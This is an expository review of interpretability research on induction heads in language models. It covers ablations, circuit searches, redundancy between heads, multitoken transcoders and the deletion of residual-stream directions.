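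The researchers then mean-ablated the top heads of each group and had the model continue lists of words. In Llama-2-7b the effects were as follows:

| Task | Without concept heads | Without token heads |
|---|---|---|
| Translation, synonyms, antonyms | much worse | little change |
| Copying nonsense tokens | little change | fails |
| Copying English words | little change | little change |

The first two rows show a double dissociation. The last row looks like redundancy, because either group can copy an ordinary word. The two groups therefore do different jobs on some inputs but can substitute for each other on others. The experiment removed only one group at a time, so it does not show how much English copying would remain if both were removed.

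With 32 token heads removed, Llama-2-7b was left with the other route, and it began to paraphrase longer passages that it had been asked to copy. It turned "in many cases have caught myself" into "I have caught myself many times". Llama-3-8b rewrote a short Python loop as a one-line expression with the same result. A measure that scored only exact matches would count these as copying failures, although much of the content survived.

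The separation was less clear in other models. Removing concept heads also made OLMo-2-7b worse at copying nonsense, and removing token heads also made Pythia-6.9b worse at translating and at producing synonyms and antonyms. Feucht and colleagues have no firm explanation, but they note that Pythia was trained on far less text and suggest that its two routes may not have fully separated. Even in Llama-2-7b, the contrast was weaker for single-token words, where copying the token and copying the word are hard to tell apart. A few heads did both jobs. For example, head 11.2, the third-strongest token copier, also attended strongly to the ends of words.

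Concept heads seem to carry meaning independently of language. When the researchers moved the outputs of the top 80 concept heads from a Spanish-to-Italian prompt into a Japanese-to-Chinese one, the model tended to translate the Spanish word into Chinese. In *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025) later used the weights of the concept heads and token heads to pick out different information from the same internal vectors. The concept heads' weights raised accuracy from 47 to 80 per cent on analogies such as "Athens − Greece + China = Beijing". The token heads' weights brought out spelling and word form, as in "coding − code + dance = dancing".

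The division between concept heads and token heads explains little of the redundancy on random tokens. The strongest concept heads in Llama-2-7b pay little attention to the next random token, with scores of up to about 0.20, so most would fall below a threshold of 0.3. A search based on the induction score would therefore find mainly token heads. The concept route cannot explain why a model has many high-scoring heads, or why it can still copy random tokens after losing several of them.

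### Translation, categories and inexact repeats

Some heads that do abstract work nevertheless pass the random-token test easily. Olsson and colleagues described three heads in a model with 13 billion parameters:

| Head's behaviour on meaningful text | Copying score | Prefix-matching score |
|---|---|---|
| Copies text literally | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Translates between English, French and German | 0.20 | 0.85 |
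| Matches lines of the same category | 0.69 | 0.94 |

The literal copier has the lowest prefix-matching score of the three, so ranking by that score would put both of the more abstract heads above it. The translation head's copying score may be low because, as Olsson and colleagues guess, later layers have to process its output before it becomes a prediction.

One test of the category head used lines such as "January bird", each followed by a number for its category. At the end of "January bird", the head attended mainly to "April fish", another month and animal, and less to "grey bird", which shares a word but belongs to a different category. On a range of such problems, the head gave about 65 per cent of its attention to the right positions. With four categories, attention spread evenly over all earlier labels would put about 25 per cent there.

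These are chosen examples, and no ablations tested them. The heads might specialize in translation or categories. Or they might be general matchers that copy literally when the text repeats exactly, since an exact repeat is the simplest case of similarity.

Research on proteins favours the general matcher, at least for one kind of inexact repeat. Many proteins, which are chains of amino acids, contain a segment that occurs twice, often with mutations in one copy. Pomerants, Nikankin and colleagues (*Induction Meets Biology*, 2026) studied two models, ESM-3 and ESM-C, that fill in a hidden amino acid from the rest of the chain. Both models were right at least 99 per cent of the time when the two copies were identical and about 79 per cent of the time when they differed by substitutions.

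For each task, the researchers looked for a circuit, a small set of attention heads and MLPs that kept at least 85 per cent of the model's performance. In ESM-3, the circuit for exact repeats contained about 14 per cent of these components, and the one for approximate repeats about 17 per cent. The circuit for approximate repeats worked fully on exact repeats, but the circuits for exact repeats did not fully recover performance on approximate repeats. In ESM-C, each task required about 25 per cent of the components, and again only the circuit for approximate repeats worked well on both tasks.

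The additional ability seemed to come from other components rather than from a second set of induction heads. Only seven of the 149 attention heads that reliably appeared in ESM-3's circuit for approximate repeats were induction heads, as were 12 of 102 in ESM-C. Many more heads attended to positions at fixed distances along the chain, and neurons in the early layers responded to groups of chemically similar amino acids. The induction heads then used the output of these components to match up the two copies. This resembles the result in Qwen, where an induction head lost its sensitivity to context when an earlier head was missing.

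Pomerants and colleagues gradually mutated one copy and estimated how much the induction heads still contributed. For repeats of 10 amino acids, the contribution dropped sharply once 30 to 40 per cent of the copy had changed. For repeats of 20 the drop came at about 70 per cent, and for repeats of 30 at 75 to 80 per cent. A long match can therefore make up for many local errors. The study treated the induction heads as a group, so the seven could differ in how much mutation each tolerates.

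### What repeated random tokens conceal

Testing induction heads on a block of random tokens followed by its copy leaves out most of the situations in which they would differ. Each token usually appears only once earlier, so a head has only one successor to copy. Nearly every match is longer than one token. The copy is exact, and the tokens together have no meaning that a head could translate or paraphrase.

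Heads with other jobs also help predict repeated random sequences. Wang and colleagues measured how much each head in GPT-2 small affects the next token on such sequences. Induction heads 5.5 and 6.9 were among the 20 largest contributors, but most of the name movers and backups from the "Mary and John" task also supported the right token. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) describes other heads in the model with middling induction scores, between 0.15 and 0.45. Head 8.3 is most active in lists and parallel phrases, and head 6.8 in comparisons built on "as". Heads like these could still do some copying after the strongest induction heads are removed, even if they don't act as backups for those heads on ordinary text.

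Even so, some of the redundancy is probably real. In GPT-2 small, head 5.5 kept attending to the right place on natural text with long matches, where head 5.1 also works. In the small models of Singh and colleagues, the additive heads all improved performance on a task that left little room for specialisation. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) compared induction scores in Pythia 160M and found that some heads had become much weaker and others stronger. We would expect this if heads can take over from one another during training, although the scores do not show whether the stronger heads took over the weaker heads' inputs.

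Some evidence also suggests that random tokens are a fair way to find induction heads. *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* (2026) scored heads on random sequences and on well-formed ones and found that the scores were distributed similarly across heads. But when it ranked heads separately on speech and on text, some reached the top 50 for only one of the two, so a test can identify the right heads without showing what each one is for.

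Induction heads therefore do overlap on repeated random sequences, but this is a poor guide to how many heads are interchangeable elsewhere. It probably overstates the overlap most where only one token matches the earlier text or where a token has been followed by several different tokens, and least where ordinary text repeats a long passage word for word. The size of the error is unknown, because the evidence on individual heads comes mostly from attention patterns, and the clearest ablation experiments removed whole groups of heads.

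Heads 5.1 and 5.5 would make a good test case. Researchers could remove each head separately and then both together, on texts with one-token matches, texts with long matches, and texts where short and long matches are followed by different tokens. If each head can do the other's job, removing either one alone should do similarly little harm on all three kinds of text. If the attention patterns reflect what the heads do, removing head 5.5 should do the most harm on one-token matches, and removing head 5.1 should do the most harm where short and long matches disagree.

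## Whether the attention head is the right unit

Removing head 5.1 or head 5.5 from GPT-2 small treats each head as a single part. But a head's output can reach dozens of later components, and perhaps only a few of those connections matter for induction. A head can also use several kinds of match, each through different directions in its weights. The attention pattern that moves a piece of information may also come from several heads added together. Researchers have therefore tried using connections, weight directions and learned features as units instead of heads. The number of parts that induction seems to need depends on which unit they choose.

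### How a circuit search works

A circuit search starts from a graph of the model that connects every attention head and MLP to each later component that can receive its output. For Pythia 410M, this graph has 384 heads but 80,581 connections. The aim is to find a small set of connections that can do a task without the others.

Makou and colleagues used such a search to find the copying circuits described earlier. Each of their texts has five random words, a target word, ten other words, and then the first five again, after which the model must predict the target. They also made a corrupted version of each text, with random words in place of the repeated five, so that the model has nothing to match. The search works as follows:

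1. Run the model on both versions and store what every component sends to every later one.
2. Take one connection and replace what it carries with its value from the corrupted text.
3. If the model's output changes by less than a set threshold, discard the connection for good. Otherwise keep it.
4. Move to the next connection, working back from the output towards the input.

When either of two connections is enough for the task, the result of the search depends on the order of the tests. The search discards whichever connection it tests first, because removing it changes nothing while the other remains. The other is then essential, so the search keeps it.

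Researchers judge a circuit mainly by its faithfulness, meaning how closely its predictions match those of the whole model. Makou and colleagues measure this with the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$\mathrm{KL} = \sum_y p_{\text{model}}(y)\,\ln\frac{p_{\text{model}}(y)}{p_{\text{circuit}}(y)}$$

which is zero if the two sets of probabilities are identical. If the model gives the right word 0.9 and a single alternative 0.1, while the circuit gives them 0.6 and 0.4, the divergence is $0.9 \ln 1.5 + 0.1 \ln 0.25$, or about 0.23. Their 75 circuits scored between 0.21 and 0.71.

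A circuit can differ this much from the model and still pick the right word, so they also measured accuracy. In the four larger models, every circuit kept at least 80 per cent of the model's accuracy. When they corrupted only the circuit's connections, accuracy fell to less than half a per cent. The circuits contained between about 3 and 31 per cent of each model's connections, but moving the threshold to the next value they had tried made a circuit two to three times larger or smaller.

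### Two circuits with few connections in common

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) deliberately searched for different circuits that perform the same task. They found one circuit for the "Mary and John" task in GPT-2 small, then searched again with a penalty on every connection the first had used. They set all connections outside each circuit to zero instead of giving them corrupted values, so the circuit had to work by itself.

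The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 of the model's roughly 32,500 connections, and both preferred the right name every time. They shared 96 connections, so their overlap was

$$\frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|} = \frac{96}{2351} \approx 4.1\%$$

The paper describes this as close to chance, although two random sets of these sizes would share only about 46 connections. In a series of 20 searches, the circuits averaged 99.6 per cent accuracy, but only 11 connections appeared in every circuit. Tests of grammar and a code-documentation task also produced pairs of accurate circuits with little overlap. Without the penalty, two searches on the "Mary and John" task that differed only in their random starting values produced circuits that overlapped by 18.5 per cent, so the penalty partly explains the very low figures.

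Chen and colleagues conclude that several mechanisms for a task are active in the ordinary model, unlike backups that respond to damage. Their experiments are good evidence that many small sets of connections can produce the right answer, but weaker evidence that the intact model uses all of them. The experiments set everything else to zero, which never happens in normal use, and a circuit might succeed under those conditions by a shortcut.

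One of Chen and colleagues' examples may be such a shortcut. A circuit of only three connections produced the right name 86.7 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. It runs from the token embeddings to the first MLP, from there to the values of head 10.7, and from that head to the output. Nothing reaches the head's queries or keys, so it should attend equally to every position. The original study of the task had found that head 10.7 lowers the logits of the names it attends to. John appears twice in the sentence and Mary once, so the head would lower John's logit more, and the circuit would produce the right name, Mary, simply because it appears less often. Chen and colleagues did not test this explanation.

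They also prove that two circuits with little overlap can both preserve a model's answers. Let $J_e(x)$ be what connection $e$ contributes to the logits on prompt $x$. The main condition is that the two circuits, $A$ and $B$, make nearly the same total contribution:

$$\max_x \left\lVert \sum_{e \in A} J_e(x) - \sum_{e \in B} J_e(x) \right\rVert_\infty \le \delta, \qquad \delta < \frac{\gamma}{2}$$

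Here $\gamma$ is the smallest lead that the model's top answer has over the runner-up. If that lead is 2 and no logit changes by more than 0.9, the top answer still leads by at least 0.2.

The proof assumes that the model has no layer normalisation, that the contributions of connections add up, at least approximately, and that each circuit's logits stay within $\delta$ of the full model's. Leaving out normalisation is a substantial simplification, given how much normalisation contributes to self-repair.

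Chen and colleagues use a counting argument to show that matching pairs exist. If there are more circuits of a given size than distinguishable sets of outputs, at least two circuits must give nearly the same outputs, and a stricter version of the count yields two with little overlap. But there can be too few circuits for the argument to work. The proof treats each head and MLP as one removable part, so GPT-2 small has 156 parts and at most about $2^{152}$ circuits of any one size. If the output on each prompt is a single number with 16 distinguishable values, $N$ prompts allow $16^N$ sets of outputs, which is more than the number of circuits once $N$ exceeds about 38.

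The experiments use a finer graph, which allows many more circuits and so loosens the limit. The count also shows only that two circuits agree with each other, which could be true even if both were equally bad. Their agreement with the full model is an assumption, so the experiments are much stronger evidence than the theorem.

The two circuits for the "Mary and John" task differ less in their components than in their connections. They use 68 and 73 per cent of the model's components, and these two sets overlap by 64 per cent. Random sets of the same sizes would overlap by about 54 per cent, so this is not strong evidence of a shared core. It does show that two circuits that share almost no connections can use many of the same heads, although none of the tasks was induction.

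### Different circuits for the same copying task

Makou and colleagues searched for copying circuits separately with words from four frequency bands, from rare to common in the model's training data, and with a mixed control set. If rare words relied on a different mechanism, the connections found only for rare words should help mainly with rare words. They found no reliable sign that the differences between the circuits mattered.

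In Pythia 1.4B, two circuits for the same band overlapped by 38.5 per cent on average, and two circuits for different bands by 36.6 per cent, so most of the variation came from repeating the search rather than from the words. Adding the connections found for only one band to those found in every condition raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on that band and by 73.3 points on the others. The connections specific to one band did not raise accuracy on their own.

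The researchers also moved the residual stream at the last position from a text in one band to a text in another. With the swap at the best layer, the four larger models predicted the target from the first text at least 94 per cent of the time. To check that their methods could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small transformers to copy after one cue and answer from memory after another. In the six models where direct ablations had confirmed two separate mechanisms, they used the circuit search and found both structural and functional differences.

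This is good evidence that the circuits for rare and common words are samples of one mechanism, but that mechanism can still contain many heads. In Pythia 1.4B, 25 heads had the induction attention pattern on these texts, and all 25 belonged to the core found in every condition. These heads also had stronger K-composition with earlier previous-token heads than other heads in their layers did. The search therefore supports the two-step account of induction, but it doesn't reduce either step to a single head.

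The core can look sufficient or insufficient for copying, depending on whether the unit is the component or the connection. When the researchers kept only the connections in the core, its accuracy in Pythia 1.4B was about 12 per cent. When they kept every outgoing connection of the core's components, accuracy rose by 85 percentage points. The same change added 22 points in Pythia 70M. Identifying the heads involved is therefore almost enough to reproduce copying in the larger model, even though the connections found in every search are not enough by themselves. Most of the missing accuracy came from connections that appeared in three or four of the five conditions.

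Chen and colleagues did not run comparable swaps between their low-overlap circuits, so those circuits could be separate mechanisms, shortcuts or partial views of one mechanism. Makou and colleagues varied only word frequency, so their result does not rule out different mechanisms for the other distinctions that induction heads seem to make, such as between short and long matches or between tokens and whole words.

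### Parts smaller than a head

Musat and colleagues divided heads into simpler operations. They trained attention-only models with five layers and one head per layer on two-hop induction, which requires two lookups in a row. They proved that, under idealised conditions, the weights can stay within a space of simple operations throughout training. These operations include attending to the previous position and matching the current token with the information written by the first head.

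For a five-layer model this space has 1,428 dimensions. After training, the researchers expressed the weights in terms of these operations and removed the least useful one at a time, until any further removal would have raised the loss above a set limit. They ran this on two trained models, with the following accuracies in per cent:

| Operations kept | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model, unchanged | 93.8 | 90.6 |
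| All 1,428 | 95.3 | 90.6 |
| Essential and aiding | 92.2 | 84.4 |
| Essential only | 59.4 | 71.9 |

The paper calls four operations in each model essential: one attends to the previous token, two carry out the lookups, and one turns the result into a prediction. The last is in the output layer, not in any head. The first model also has three aiding operations, and the second has one.

The main text describes the benefit of the aiding operations as marginal, but removing them lowers accuracy by 33 percentage points in the first model and 12.5 in the second. According to an appendix, they do much more than refine the result in the first model. The operations called "essential" are those in the standard account of induction, but a model can also depend heavily on the aiding ones.

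A head can have more than one role and can share a matching rule with another head. In the first model, the heads in layers 3 and 4 each combine an essential operation with an aiding one. The head in layer 2 has only an aiding operation, which uses the same matching rule as the essential operation in layer 3. A search that kept or removed whole heads would find the heads in layers 1 to 4 but would not show how the operations are divided among them.

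These models had only one head per layer, so the experiment could not show how heads in the same layer share work. It also covered only two models, on an artificial task harder than ordinary induction. Still, it shows that counting heads can hide both duplication and a mixture of roles.

### Features that draw on several heads

An attentional function can also span more than one head. In *Progress on Attention* (2025), Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues described several attempts at Anthropic to study attention superposition in real language models. They asked readers to treat the results like preliminary findings shared at a lab meeting.

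Their most successful tool was the multitoken transcoder, a separate network that learns to predict the output of one layer from the residual stream entering it. It has three parts:

1. An encoder looks at each earlier position and decides which learned features are active there. A feature might stand for a particular token or topic.
2. Each feature has a list of weights, called its head loadings, which combine the attention patterns of the layer's existing heads into a pattern for that feature. This pattern moves the feature's activity to later positions.
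3. A decoder turns the activity that arrives at each position into a vector.

If $z_f(j)$ is the activity of feature $f$ at position $j$, $c_{f,h}$ is its loading on head $h$ and $d_f$ is the direction it writes in, the prediction at position $i$ is, leaving out constant terms,

$$\hat{y}_i = \sum_f d_f \sum_{j \le i} \left(\sum_h c_{f,h}\, a^{h}_{i,j}\right) z_f(j)$$

A feature with a loading of 1 on one head and 0 on the rest follows that head's attention pattern. The transcoder can also include a pattern in which each position attends only to itself, which lets it represent computation that moves no information between positions.

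Jermyn and colleagues trained transcoders with 100,000 features on a model with 18 layers. The features that clearly corresponded to induction relied mainly on heads already known to be induction heads, which supports the usual identification of those heads because the transcoder was not given a list of them. Several of these features often had almost identical head loadings, which suggests that one induction pattern carries many pieces of information. The method does not show whether that pattern comes from one head or from a fixed mixture of several.

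To test for superposition, the researchers trained another version in which each feature could use only one head. At the same prediction error, this version usually needed two to four times as many active features. Its features were also harder to interpret and more often linked tokens that seemed unrelated.

A small example shows how such a penalty can arise. Suppose that head 1 gives 0.7 of its attention to B and 0.3 to an irrelevant token X, while head 2 gives 0.3 to X and 0.7 to the first token of the text. A feature with loadings of 1 and $-1$ has these weights:

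| | B | X | First token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head 1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Head 2 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Head 1 minus head 2 | 0.7 | 0 | −0.7 |

If the feature is active at B and X but not at the first token, the combination moves only the information from B. With one head per feature, the model would need two features instead of one, on head 1 and head 2, to cancel the contribution from X.

Exact copies of a head would not cause this penalty, because a feature could use the pattern of either copy. The result therefore suggests something beyond duplication, and Jermyn and colleagues took it as moderate evidence for attention superposition. However, they measured the penalty over all the features in a layer. Induction features might have contributed much less than the average, particularly since they relied mainly on known heads. Measuring the penalty separately for those features would show whether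 induction itself depends on attention superposition.

The transcoder also takes its attention patterns from the existing heads, so it cannot explain why they attend where they do. When the researchers tried to break the patterns into simpler query and key features, about a thousand induction features accounted for nearly all the useful effect. Some matched surnames, and others matched words for directions or syllables beginning with C or K within words. But the features reproduced the original patterns well only when very many were active at once. Even if these results hold up, they do not establish how many independent matching rules a single induction head contains.

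### Features shared between layers

Jermyn and colleagues also looked for features that span two layers. They chose layers 4 and 10 of the same 18-layer model because these had the clearest induction heads. They trained sparse autoencoders on the heads' value vectors, which contain the information each head can copy. One autoencoder covered layer 4, one covered layer 10, and one covered both. At the same error, the joint autoencoder needed about half as many active features as the two separate ones combined.

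They see this saving as significant evidence that attention uses representations that cross layers. It shows that the values in the two layers have a lot in common, but their heads may not work together. Information about a token can remain in the residual stream from layer 4 to layer 10, and heads in both layers can read it. A joint autoencoder then needs only one feature for that information, while two separate autoencoders need one each, which could account for the whole saving. Since a head computes its values before it applies its attention weights, the heads could share this content while attending to different places.

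Together, the experiments made the researchers more confident that attention superposition exists across heads and layers. A year later, Luger and colleagues, also at Anthropic, still had no confirmed example of it. For induction, the transcoder results favour a group of recognisable heads over a function spread across heads that look unrelated to it.

### Deleting two directions from the residual stream

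*The Communication Map of a Transformer* uses directions in the residual stream as units instead of heads. The study first looks for directions that many components share. For each matrix $X$ that a head uses to read from or write to the stream, and for the matrices that handle tokens and positions, it computes a normalised measure of the directions involved and adds these together:

$$S = \sum_X \frac{XX^\top}{\operatorname{tr}(XX^\top)}$$

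For a direction $v$ of length 1, $v^\top S v$ is its total coupling to all these matrices. The study takes the ten leading directions by this measure and picks the two that carry the most information about position relative to information about tokens. It deletes them from the stream before every layer and before the final prediction:

$$x \leftarrow x - VV^\top x$$

where the columns of $V$ are the two directions. The deletion removed 82 to 96 per cent of the induction gain in six models. The table also shows the effect of deleting the two directions along which the stream varies most on ordinary text, which a standard method called principal component analysis (PCA) identifies. Losses are in nats.

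| Model | Gain destroyed, chosen pair (%) | Added loss on ordinary text | Gain destroyed, PCA pair (%) | Added loss on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 92.3 | 1.6 | 87.4 | 7.0 |
| GPT-2-medium | 82.5 | 3.4 | 88.5 | 7.7 |
| GPT-2-large | 81.8 | 1.3 | 86.6 | 3.4 |
| Pythia-160m | 95.8 | 8.1 | 42.0 | 3.8 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 85.9 | 9.7 | 78.0 | 7.2 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 89.5 | 8.6 | 84.5 | 8.2 |

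Random pairs of directions reduced the gain by at most 3 per cent and raised the loss on ordinary text by at most 0.2 nats, so the chosen directions matter. The study left out GPT-Neo-125M because random pairs reduced its gain by 60 to 98 per cent.

Deleting the directions also damages ordinary prediction, which makes it hard to call them specific to induction. A loss increase of 1.3 nats divides the typical probability of the right token by about 3.7, and an increase of 9.7 nats divides it by about 16,000. Guessing evenly among 50,000 tokens gives a loss of 10.8 nats, so after the deletion Pythia-2.8B would do worse than guessing if its original loss was above 1.1 nats. A model damaged this badly would lose many abilities besides induction.

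The GPT-2 models show some evidence of selectivity. In GPT-2 small, the chosen pair destroyed slightly more of the gain than the PCA pair while adding less than a quarter as much loss on ordinary text. A plausible reason is that GPT-2 stores position information in the residual stream, where previous-token heads can use it to find the preceding position. This explanation is less convincing for Pythia, whose heads can compare positions without reading them from the stream. Performance on ordinary text also suffered most in the Pythia models.

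General damage to a model does not always destroy the gain to the same extent. In Pythia-6.9B, deleting the two coordinates with the largest typical values added 8.4 nats to the loss on ordinary text but removed only 36.5 per cent of the gain. This suggests that the chosen pair is somewhat selective, but a model can keep much of its gain while copying badly, as Pythia 160M did without its top five heads. Testing other abilities after deletions that do equal damage to ordinary text would be more informative.

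Even if deleting two directions impaired only induction, that would not show that they perform it, because they could merely carry information that many heads need. In GPT-2 small, removing the community of 30 heads described earlier destroyed slightly more of the gain than deleting the two directions did, and did about a third as much damage to performance on ordinary text. Some of that difference may come from the method, since deleting the directions also removes the average signal along them, which mean ablation keeps.
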